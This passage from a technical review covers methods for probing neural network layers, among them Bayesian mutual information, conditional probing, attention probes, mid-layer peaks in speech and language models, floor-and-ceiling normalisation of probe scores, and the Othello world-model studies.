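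If complexity is the number of weights, a probe with four weights can reach 100% accuracy on the late layer of the invented language. On the early layer, a probe with five weights can reach at most 87.5%, because a linear rule can get "dog", "eat" and only three quarters of the uses of "love" right. The network with 13 weights reaches 100% there.

*Pareto Probing* measured the complexity of linear probes by the size of their weight matrices, and found that fastText and arbitrary word vectors beat BERT on parts of speech at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. It attributed this to the task being too easy, since looking each word up in a dictionary made from the training data gives the right part of speech for 86% of English words. It then set a harder task, reconstructing a sentence's whole dependency tree, and measured complexity by how well the probe could memorise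 shuffled answers. On this task, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where it scored 0.25 against 0.27.

### Limiting the data

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, locate the difficulty in the task and not in the probe. Their question is how much a learner gains from a representation after seeing a given number of labelled examples. For a set d_N of N examples, the Bayesian mutual information is

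I_θ(H_k→Y | d_N) = H_θ(Y | d_N) − H_θ(Y | H_k, d_N).

Each term on the right is a cross-entropy, the average loss on new data for a learner θ that has updated its prior on the N examples. The learner has access to the representation only in the second term.

In the invented language, a learner could keep a separate tally for each pattern of activations and start by giving both tags equal probability. After k consistent examples of a pattern, it gives the right tag a probability of (k+1)/(k+2). The early layer has 12 patterns and the late layer has 6, so examples of each pattern accumulate half as fast on the early layer. After 16 examples in exactly the expected proportions, the Bayesian mutual information is 0.50 bits for the early layer and 0.66 for the late one. After 160, the values are 0.90 and 0.95, and both approach 1 bit as the data grow.

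With unlimited data, Bayesian mutual information converges to the mutual information if the learner's beliefs can represent the true distribution, and to V-information if they can't. Pimentel and Cotterell count this as an advantage over description length, which grows without limit as the data set does. The data processing inequality does not apply to Bayesian mutual information, and a learner with little data can even do worse with a representation than without it. In their experiments on English dependency labels, BERT and similar models gave negative values when examples were scarce, because the probes overfitted to high-dimensional vectors. FastText gave positive values from the same small samples.

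These curves also weaken the complaint in *Pareto Probing* that part-of-speech tagging is too easy to be useful, because the task is hard with few training examples and representations differ in how quickly a probe learns it. *Probing Graph Representations* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski, 2023) applied the measure to networks that process molecules and found that some networks with random weights carried as much information about certain chemical properties as trained ones.

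### Separating context from the word

None of these measures removes the confusion that Hewitt and Liang noticed, in which a layer scores well simply because the probe can identify the word. Hewitt and colleagues address it by giving the probe the word in any case. One probe receives the word's embedding B together with the layer's vector, another receives B together with zeros, and the researcher subtracts the second score from the first. With cross-entropy as the score, the difference estimates a conditional form of V-information:

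I_V(H_k→Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, H_k).

In the invented language, a linear probe gets half a bit from the word alone. The early layer adds nothing to this, and the late layer adds another half bit. Subtracting the word's score from the layer's score would give the same answers here, but it can fail when a layer discards the word. Suppose a still later layer had a single activation, equal to 1 for "love" as a noun, −1 for "love" as a verb and 0 for the other words. A linear probe would get half a bit from this layer, the same as from the word, so subtraction would give a gain of zero. Conditional probing would give a gain of half a bit, because the activation distinguishes the noun "love" from the verb, which the word alone cannot do.

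Measured by simple subtraction, ELMo's first recurrent layer had 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech beyond the embedding layer, and the second had 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer still had more, but half of its apparent advantage over the second came from information already in the embeddings. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part available from the word embeddings faded, while the part that depends on context remained accessible in much deeper layers. Conditioning did not change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

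Hewitt and colleagues accept the theorem about BERT but reject its premise, writing that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". They treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property, so a successful linear probe supports the hypothesis that the encoding is linear.

### Matching the probe to the network

V can also come from the network itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, argue that a probe should have the same form as the component that receives the layer's activations, so that it measures how much that component could extract. For the last hidden layer of a typical classifier, this gives a linear probe. Inside a transformer, attention heads are the components that combine information from different words, so the probe there should be an attention head.

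For the invented language, how much the matching probe extracts from the early layer depends on what follows that layer. The probe extracts half a bit if a linear output follows directly, and the full bit, as much as from the late layer, if two ReLU units and a linear output follow.

An attention head multiplies the vectors of words i and j by two matrices, K and Q, takes the inner product of the results as a score, and turns the scores into weights w_ij with a softmax. Pimentel and colleagues built a probe of the same form, training new matrices so that the weights would describe the sentence's dependency tree. The probe's probability for a tree is the product of the weights along its edges, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees. A formula based on the matrix–tree theorem computes this sum without listing the trees.

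They used a larger network to estimate that the vectors contain 31.2 bits about the tree of an average English sentence. The attention probe extracted up to 28.0 of these bits (90%) from BERT, at layer 7, and up to 25.5 from RoBERTa, at layer 9. A more restricted probe, which forced K and Q to be equal, as some earlier work had in effect done, recovered at most 23 bits. An untrained network with BERT's design did not give comparable results, so training had made the trees accessible. The 90% figure is approximate because the 31.2 bits are themselves an estimate from a trained network.

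BERT's attention heads do not necessarily extract the information that a head could extract. When Pimentel and colleagues put the weights of BERT's heads into the same formula, no head came close to reproducing the dependency trees. Each head might use part of the information, or the model might not use it in this form at all.

### Probing practice since the dispute

No single measure has replaced the others. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents control tasks and selectivity as a way to check whether a high score reflects the representation or the probe's capacity.

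Researchers have also adapted control tasks to test for confounds other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the paper's main analysis did better on real labels than on shuffled ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average difference was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

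Some researchers also still interpret probe scores as mutual information. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) studied transformers that predict a missing label in a table from other, labelled rows. They fitted logistic regression to the activations at each layer and treated its performance as an approximation of the mutual information between the activations and the label. They found that a probe trained on one layer worked better on later layers than on earlier ones, and concluded that each layer adds new features while preserving the old ones.

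If the labelled rows stay fixed and a new row's activations depend only on those rows and on its own earlier activations, the data processing inequality applies to the row's complete state. In that case, the added features are new inputs for the probe, but they contain no information that was missing from the row's earlier complete state.

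## Speech and language models whose middle layers are easiest to read

In most of the image classifiers above, linear probes for the trained classes did best at or near the last layer, or levelled off before it, as in the tunnel effect. In speech and language models, probes often do best in the middle layers and worse towards the end. These models learn to predict missing or upcoming parts of their input, and researchers then probe them for other properties, such as which word a recording contains. The decline in the later layers can reflect lost information, lower accessibility or both.

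### Words and phonemes in a speech model

Choi and colleagues examined XLS-R, a speech model with 24 transformer layers and 300 million parameters, trained on unlabelled speech in many languages. They took recordings in six languages, cut out single words and single phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), and passed each clip through the model on its own. Dropping the rare classes left 76 words and 99 phonemes. At each layer, they averaged the activations over time, fitted a linear probe, and used its cross-entropy to compute a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the label. For 76 words, this information can't exceed 6.2 bits.

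The bound for words peaked in the middle layers and then fell, while the bound for phonemes had no such peak. To test whether the late layers had lost information about the words, Choi and colleagues retrained all the layers above layer k, together with a linear classifier at the end, to recognise the words. This fine-tuning extracted more information than the linear probe did. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, which they tried at five depths, extracted an amount in between. The late layers therefore still contained information about the words that a linear probe could not use.

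Choi and colleagues explain the peak as a trade-off. The true label information can only stay the same or fall with depth, while the classes become easier to separate, so the linear estimate is highest at an intermediate layer. This is possible, but the experiment does not show how much of the estimate's drop after the peak comes from lost information.

The fine-tuning curve can't settle the question, because the retrained part of the network shrinks with depth, from almost the whole network at the first layer to only a linear classifier at the last. Retraining everything above layer 5 could always match the best result from retraining everything above layer 6, since layer 6 could be left unchanged. The best possible fine-tuning estimate therefore never rises with depth, and it can fall even if every layer contains the same information. Choi and colleagues found a steep drop near the end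 and attribute it to this shrinking capacity.

Averaging over time also complicates the results, as averaging over positions did for the image classifiers. If an early layer's activations at each moment depended only on the sound at that moment, "pat" and "tap" could have the same average. Once attention has mixed in the neighbouring sounds, the averages can differ, so part of the rise towards the middle layers may be a real increase in the information in the averaged vector.

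The peak also depends on the choice of words. As Choi and colleagues raised the minimum number of examples per word, leaving fewer, more common words, the peak gradually disappeared. The share of the label's entropy that fine-tuning extracted stayed about the same. They conclude that harder tasks produce the peak, though the change affected both the number of words and the number of examples of each.

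### What the margin between classes guarantees

Choi and colleagues also propose a measure of how good a representation is for a linear probe: the margin, or the width of the gap between the classes. For two equally frequent labels that a linear probe can separate with margin d, they state that

|I(Y;H_k) − probe's estimate| < e^(−d),

in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

One step in the printed proof wrongly assumes that the average of e^T is never larger than e raised to the average of T, where T is the probe's score for the correct label. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the reverse is true, and the step is valid only if T is constant. For instance, if T is 0 for half the examples and 2 for the other half, the average of e^T is 4.19, while e raised to the average of T is 2.72.

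For an estimate based on cross-entropy, the bound still holds, and a shorter argument proves it. Suppose that the correct label's score exceeds the wrong label's score by at least d in every example. Softmax then gives the correct label a probability of at least 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so

cross-entropy ≤ ln(1 + e^(−d)) < e^(−d).

Since the representation determines the label, the label information equals the label's full entropy, and the estimate falls short of it by exactly the cross-entropy. The probe that Choi and colleagues construct in their proof has such a score gap. With two labels, a gap of 3 limits the error to 0.07 bits. With 76 labels, the limit for a gap of d is ln(1 + 75e^(−d)) nats, so a gap of 3 still allows an error of 2.2 bits, and a gap of 10 allows at most 0.005 bits.

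However, doubling W and b doubles the gap without moving the boundary. As with the single tanh neuron, the margin therefore matters only when something limits the weights, such as a penalty, a cap or a short training run.

Suppose the vector of weights that produces the score difference has a length of at most 10. If the nearest activations lie 0.1 from the boundary, the guaranteed gap is 1 and the error can be as large as 0.45 bits. If they lie 0.5 from it, the guaranteed gap is 5 and the error is at most 0.01 bits. Like the distances between prompts, margins grow when the activation vectors merely get longer, so comparisons between layers have to account for vector length.

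### Middle layers in language models

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). In these tasks, a model turns each text into a vector, and a simple method uses the vectors to classify, group or rank the texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

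*Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) earlier gave figures for three models: LLM2Vec, a language model adapted to produce text vectors; Pythia, an ordinary left-to-right transformer; and Mamba, a state-space model, which processes text without attention.

| Model | Average score, last layer | Average score, best layer | Tasks on which another layer beat the last |
|---|---|---|---|
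| LLM2Vec 8B | 64.7% | 66.8% | 100% |
| Pythia 410M | 49.8% | 53.3% | 96.6% |
| Mamba 130M | 46.9% | 50.9% | 100% |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Pythia 410M has 24 layers, so even if they were all equally good, the last layer would lose on about 96% of the tasks by chance. The best-layer averages are also somewhat too high, because the layer was chosen after the scores were known. Intermediate layers also did better than the last when each layer's score was averaged over all 32 tasks, which reduces the effect of chance.

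The position of the peak depends on how researchers turn the token vectors into a single vector. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, compared 25 models on 13 data sets. When they averaged the vectors of all tokens, the best layer was an early one in 61.1% of the runs. When they used only the vector of the CLS token, which some models place at the start of a text to represent the whole, the best layer was a late one in 66.8%. An average includes information from every word from the first layer onwards, while the vector at a single position contains information about the other words only after attention has moved it there.

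In the main comparison by Batra and colleagues, the best layer beat the last by 3.0 percentage points on average, and the last layer was best in 23.5% of cases. Results vary at least as much outside text. In *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a study of video models, six of the seven models had an intermediate layer that beat the last one on at least one task. But Qwen3-VL did best at its last layer, and the PE-AV models did best at their first video layer on one data set.

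### One layer, different properties

How probe performance changes across layers can differ a lot between properties of the same text. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested how well a probe can identify a token from the vector at its position. They used versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two models trained to produce text vectors. The probe performed very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle. Its performance partly recovered in later layers, then fell again near the end.

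By the injectivity theorem, the information about the current token almost surely stays at its maximum throughout a left-to-right model, so the curve shows only changes in accessibility. (One of the models uses attention in both directions, which the theorem does not cover.)

However, the exact shape may depend on the probe, which multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and picks the token whose input embedding points in the most similar direction. An ordinary linear probe, with separate weights for every token, might find the token in some middle layers where this one fails.

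In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) compared how well probes could identify a word's lexeme (the dictionary word it belongs to, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense or plural) in 25 models and six languages. In English, a linear probe's accuracy for inflection stayed between about 0.9 and 1.0 at all depths, while accuracy for the lexeme started at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell with depth. The contrast was largest in Turkish, where accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25 for the lexeme but stayed at about 0.8 to 0.9 for inflection.

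So a late layer can be nearly as good as an early one for reading a word's grammatical form, but much worse for reading which word it is. Li and Subramani acknowledge that part of this difference may come from the tasks themselves, since there are far more lexemes than inflections and many lexemes are rare. These facts are the same at every layer, so on their own they can't explain why the lexeme curve falls while the inflection curve stays flat. But they could make the lexeme probe more sensitive to a small change in the representation.

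How a property is defined can affect whether a linear probe can read it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe an experiment on a small language model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes classified discs as black or white with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but they classified discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent with 99% accuracy at the fourth of seven layers. A disc's colour depends on the XOR of two bits, whether it belongs to the player to move and whether that player is black, and a linear probe can't compute an XOR even if it can read each bit separately.

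### Why the last layers become harder to read

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a weighted sum of the activations in the last layer, and training adjusts the whole network to improve these scores. After "The capital of France is", the vector at the last position has to produce a high score for "Paris". Earlier layers have already used the fact that the current token is "is", and strong activations that still encode it could interfere with the scores. The information can survive in weak or nonlinear form, but nothing in the training objective keeps it easy to read.

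Voita and colleagues tested the effect of the objective by training transformers with the same data, design and initial weights on different tasks. In the left-to-right language model, their estimate of information about the current token fell with depth, while information about the next token rose. In a translation model, where the identity of each word remains useful, the estimate for the current token fell much less steeply. In the masked model, which has to output the token at the current position, the estimate recovered at the top. Doubts about cluster-based estimates do not weaken this comparison, since only the objective differed.

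Li and Subramani probed two models at several stages of training and found that a word's lexeme tended to become harder to read as training continued, while accuracy for inflection was high from the earliest stages. Inflection may remain easy to read because it limits which words can come next. For example, "are" is much more likely than "is" after "the dogs".

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found in *Internal Planning in Language Models* that next-token predictions draw most on the last layers and the most recent tokens. They compressed groups of activations into a limited number of codes and estimated the mutual information between the codes. This avoids training a probe for each property, but the result depends on what the codes preserve.

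Skean and colleagues also attribute the pattern to the training objective, and tested this on image models. In four transformers that do not generate images from left to right, probe accuracy on ImageNet classes rose up to the final layers. In AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image much as a language model predicts the next token, accuracy peaked at intermediate layers. But left-to-right prediction can't be the only cause, because BERT, which fills in masked words, also does best at intermediate layers on the text tasks.

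The objective explains the decline at the end better than it explains the middle of the curve. Skean and colleagues suggest that middle layers do well because they compress the text and remove irrelevant detail. Rizwan and colleagues, however, found that scores on several kinds of MTEB task improved over the early layers, dipped at about 40% to 60% of the depth, then recovered and usually peaked in the last few layers. The two groups used different models and tasks. They agree that the final layer is often not the best, but disagree about whether the most compressed layers are the most useful.

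Both groups measure compression with prompt entropy, which is not mutual information. They take the vectors of all tokens in a text, calculate the share of their total squared size that lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and compute the entropy of these shares. Multiplying a single activation by 1,000 can bring this entropy close to zero without losing any information. Li and Subramani found a similar pattern in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, where a few components explained almost all the variance, and this coincided with a few extremely large activations. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, some activations reached about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in a Llama model. Linear probes remained accurate in these layers, so a low prompt entropy does not show that a layer has discarded information about the text.

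### Do transformers favour linearly readable features?

If the last layers serve next-token prediction, it is less obvious why so many other properties are linearly accessible in the middle layers, where no linear classifier read them during the model's training. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the design of transformers makes this linear accessibility necessary.

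Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a shared state, which later layers read. Attention multiplies this state by matrices to copy information between positions, and the output layer multiplies the final state by another matrix to compute its scores. Suppose such a component obtains a feature as a weighted sum w·h of the activations h. Two texts with the same value of the feature must then give the same sum, so their states can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The component therefore reads the feature along the same direction in every text.

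This argument is correct, but it assumes much of its conclusion. Saurez and colleagues restrict the theorem to "communicable" features, which they define partly as features that can be recovered linearly, so the theorem doesn't show that a transformer has to communicate most of its features linearly. Many components apply a nonlinear function after their first matrix. The small XOR network also begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, and it uses a label that no linear probe can read from them. The weights attention gives to different positions depend on products of two states, an exception that Saurez and colleagues mention.

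They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing its usual linear output layer with a nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on new examples, while a linear probe on the activations feeding that network reached only about 20%. In some runs with other random starting weights, the model arranged the numbers in a regular circular pattern, and the linear probe succeeded too. A nonlinear output therefore allows a linearly readable representation but doesn't require one. This result concerns the layer just before the output, where a linear output layer could have reached 95% only if the answer was linearly accessible.

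Lee and colleagues point out a similar gap in earlier theories, which derive linear structure from the softmax output and cover only the last layer. They list as an open problem why experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. The theories and experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the theories concern features that determine the next token, while the experiments often probe for properties such as sentiment, truthfulness or political perspective. A linear output layer gives no reason to expect these properties to be easiest to read in the last layer, but it also doesn't explain why they are easy to read in the middle.

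Another possible reason, noted in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), is that layer normalisation, which rescales the state, may favour features that depend on the state's direction rather than its length. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that the training data also matter. Relations whose members often occur together in the data, such as a country and its capital, tend to have a linear form in the model, while rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive, do not.

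*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes features that a model represents linearly, as a sum of directions multiplied by their strengths, from linearly accessible features, whose strengths a linear reader can recover. For example, suppose a layer with two activations represents three features linearly, along directions 120 degrees apart, with at most one active at a time. The three directions add up to zero, so a linear reader that returns 1 for the first direction and 0 for an empty state can't return 0 for both of the others. The features' strengths are therefore not fully linearly accessible, although projecting the state onto a feature's direction and applying a ReLU recovers that feature's strength exactly.

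*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) provides the best-known evidence against the claim that every feature is a single direction. It reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days. A linear probe can still read the day easily, because a line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six. The probe has trouble only with some groupings of days. For example, no line in the plane of the circle separates Monday and Thursday from the other five days.

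Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, question whether the circle of weekdays is continuous. In Llama-3.1-8B, they moved the activations for a weekday around the circle at an early layer and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. The effect was small near each day and large in between, as if the model had seven separate states. The gaps between days do not seem to encode the time of day, since naming a clock time moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activations along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but moving them in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. The time of day thus has its own direction, almost perpendicular to the plane of the weekdays, so a linear probe can read it separately from the day.

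## Probing claims about language models compared with what the text already reveals

A probe on a deep layer can score well just because the property is easy to guess from the text. For example, if many of the place names in a test contain the word "Brooklyn", a classifier that sees only their spelling can locate many of them. In October 2026, Garg proposed comparing every probe score with what a simple model can predict from the input and with the most that anything could predict from the whole input.

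### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Suppose a probe predicts a numerical property Y, and its score is R², the share of the variance of Y that it explains on new examples. The researcher first chooses O, a simple part or summary of the input X. The floor is the best R² that any predictor could reach from O alone, and the ceiling is the best that any predictor could reach from X:

floor = 1 − E[Var(Y|O)] / Var(Y)

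ceiling = 1 − E[Var(Y|X)] / Var(Y).

The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the normalised score U is the share of it that the probe recovers:

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The network computes H_k from X, so no probe on H_k can predict Y better than the best predictor from X. This ceiling applies the reasoning of the data processing inequality to squared error. A probe can score below the floor, and a score at or below it is no evidence that the layer contains anything about Y beyond what O reveals.

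For example, let Y be the sum of two independent, normally distributed numbers with equal variance. The input contains the first number exactly (this is O) and the second with added noise of the same variance. The floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.75, so a probe with an R² of 0.6 has a U of 0.4. If the noise variance triples, the ceiling drops to 0.625, and a probe that still recovers 40% of the gap between floor and ceiling has an R² of 0.55. If the noise variance again equals that of the second number, but the second number accounts for only a tenth of the variance of Y, the floor is 0.9 and the ceiling is 0.95, so a U of 0.4 corresponds to an R² of 0.92.

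### A lower score from noisier data

Garg tested the method on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. Each study i reports an effect and its sampling variance σ_i², which measures the uncertainty due to its limited sample. The true effects also differ between studies, with a variance τ² that the network isn't given. The best weight for a study is 1/(σ_i² + τ²), so the network has to infer τ² from the spread of the reported effects. The probe predicted the logarithm of the sum of these weights. O contained only the sampling variances, and Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly.

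| Data | Floor | Probe's R² | Ceiling | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Shifted, with noisier studies | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The fall from 0.64 to 0.40 reflects noisier data rather than a worse representation in the network. Noisier studies contain less information about τ², so the ceiling fell too, and the probe recovered about the same share of the headroom as before.

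Conditional probing, which has a baseline but no ceiling, would have suggested the opposite. With linear readers throughout, the gain from adding the activations to O fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom for linear readers fell almost in proportion, from 0.62 to 0.33.

Although U stayed stable, the network's prediction error rose at least twelvefold on the shifted data. Its error was within 3% of that of an estimator given τ² on familiar data, but more than twice that estimator's error on the shifted data. Some of this gap must come from τ² being harder to infer, but the network may also have made poorer use of what it could still infer.

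Garg also probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends on how much a gene's activity varies between cells. The probe's R² was 0.81 on one data set and 0.57 on another. But the floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the probe recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

### Four published claims

Garg then re-examined four well-known claims about what language models represent. For three of them, O consisted of counts of short letter sequences and, in two cases, also counts of words and word pairs. For the fourth, which concerned the board game Othello, O was a summary of the moves.

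Such counts preserve most of the text, so an unlimited reader with enough knowledge of the world could predict nearly as much from them as from the text itself. The floors in these tests measure only what a few standard predictors can learn from O with the probe's own training data, so they are closer to V-information. A stronger predictor could raise the floor and lower U. Garg could not estimate the ceiling for the three text-based claims and set it to 1, which can only make a positive U too low. These two errors bias U in opposite directions, so its values are approximate.

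The scores below are R² for coordinates and accuracy for everything else. The scores for places and truth come from the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters.

| Property | Floor | Probe score | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Coordinates of places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
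| Truth, tested on a new kind of statement | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age group | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares as mine, yours or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes can read a place's coordinates from Llama 2's activations at the end of the place's name. Spelling explains much of the score for the world and for the United States, but the activations add a good deal more, so the claim holds up there. The claim does not hold up for New York City, where the 70-billion-parameter model scored within the floor's margin of error and a smaller one scored below the floor, at 0.22. Because the largest model did best on the city, Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might form a map of it. Garg notes that a larger model may instead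 make better use of the borough names and numbers in the place names. Among the date tasks, U in the 70-billion-parameter model was 0.86 for the release dates of songs, films and books but only 0.54 for news headlines.

Marks and Tegmark reported that true and false statements lie along a common direction in the activations. Within most of their data sets, predictions of truth from wording alone were hardly better than chance, but on two sets of number comparisons they were 97% and 99% accurate. A probe's high accuracy on those two sets is therefore weak evidence that it detects truth. Testing a probe on a different kind of statement from those it was trained on is more informative, because cues in the wording rarely carry over. Probes trained on both sets of number comparisons identified correct Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while predictors that used only the wording did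 no better than chance.

The claim about truth therefore still holds, but it depends on the probe's training data. When the training set contained only "larger than" statements and the test set only "smaller than" statements, the wording-based predictor was wrong every time, because the same pair of numbers now had the opposite answer. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model was right only 7% of the time, so it too had mostly learned which number was larger rather than which statement was true. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model was right 55% of the time.

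Chen and others reported that linear probes can read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that saw only the text of the conversations reached 92% to 98%. Language models had written these conversations while playing users with the given attributes, which made the attributes obvious from the text. The probe scores therefore do not support the claim that the chat model forms an internal representation of its user, but they do not refute it either, because a network can also represent a property that is obvious from the text. U is of little use here because the text classifier's scores are so close to 100% that a difference of two percentage points between it and the probe gives a U of 0.27 for gender.

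### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips any opposing discs it encloses in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network's input contained only the names of the squares played, and it learned to predict legal next moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

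Li and colleagues then fitted probes to identify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error of at least 20% at every layer, not much better than the 27% they reached on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7% in the trained network but only to 25% in the untrained one. The nonlinear probes had therefore not simply learned to reconstruct the board from the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

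Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network using the relabeling described earlier, in which each disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player to move and "yours" otherwise. With these labels, linear probes became almost perfectly accurate. The labels suit the task because the rules are the same for both players, so the network can use one procedure for every move. Some of its attention heads attend only to the moves of one player, which are every second move.

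The low score of Nanda and colleagues' black-and-white linear probes follows from the XOR described earlier. Just under half of the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 73% of the time. Their probes did only slightly better than that. A probe fitted only to positions where Black was to move could have read colour as accurately as ownership, because the two labels coincide there.

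Garg's floor for Othello uses which player placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but ignores all flips. A nonlinear predictor using these features labels squares as black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, and a linear one reaches 77%. Both beat the linear probe on the activations, which scores 74.5%. Adding the activations to these features barely changed the accuracy with the black and white labels, but raised it by 18 percentage points with "mine" and "yours". The evidence for the claim about the board is therefore clearest with the "mine" and "yours" labels, where U is 0.92. The moves determine the board completely, so the ceiling is known to be exactly 1.

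The result for nonlinear probes depends more on the choice of O. Garg's nonlinear probe identified black, white and empty squares with 89% accuracy, which closes 45% of the gap between this floor and perfect accuracy. With a cruder O, only the square's position and the move number, the same probe closed 72% of the gap. Its accuracy was lower than in the original study, probably because it learned from fewer positions.

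Two other studies suggest that the finding extends to other networks and methods. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for the relabelled board works even in a single-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained several larger language models on the game and matched their representations to squares on the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy.

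### Readable information and information the network uses

A high U shows that a layer makes a property easier to predict than O does, but not that the network relies on the property. Researchers can test for reliance only by changing the activations.

Nanda and colleagues did this for Othello by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, as if a disc had changed owner. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors with the added direction and 2.72 without it. Li and colleagues had earlier reached 0.12 by adjusting the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output matched the altered board. Both methods usually had to change more than one layer, because later layers still received unaltered information from earlier ones.

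These experiments show that the move predictions depend on the board representation, but they don't rule out other influences. From about the middle of the game, correct move predictions often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board did. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough when few squares remain empty. Altering the board representation still worked at this stage, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, so the network may use both the board representation and simpler cues.

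*Amnesic Probing* (2020) instead removes a property from the activations. The standard technique fits a linear probe, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats this until no linear probe can find the property. The altered activations then go to the output layer, and any change in the predictions indicates how much they relied on what was removed. In the paper's experiments on BERT, word prediction did not necessarily rely on properties that a probe could read accurately.

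A probe can read information that the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer has two independent activations, a and b, each equal to +1 or −1, and the network's answer is the sign of a. A linear probe reads both with 100% accuracy, but deleting b changes no answers, while deleting a reduces the network's accuracy to chance.

Suppose a network uses property a but not property b, and the two agree 90% of the time. A procedure that deletes directions until no linear probe can predict b will also delete a, because a predicts b. The network's answers then drop to chance, which can wrongly suggest that it used b. The procedure can also miss a property that the network does use, such as the XOR of two bits, because it deletes nothing when no linear probe finds the property. Deleting many directions can harm the network's performance regardless of what they encode, so a fair test compares the result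 with deleting the same number of random directions.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task required a grammatical property, such as a verb's tense or the number of its subject, with models whose task did not. Probes for the property did about equally well on both kinds of model. This held even when the models learned their word embeddings from scratch, so pretrained embeddings cannot explain the result. Together with the accurate probes on an ELMo with random recurrent weights, described earlier, this shows that a network can preserve a property in readable form even when its task does not require it.

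### When a probe finds an answer that the model misses

Sometimes a probe can recover the correct answer from a model's activations even though the model gives a wrong one. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, using prompts that contained "KEY1 = [apple]", then "KEY2 = [banana]", and ended with a question about the value of KEY1. Filler text between these parts repeated the competing word, "banana", 12 times. The values came from a set of about 50 words.

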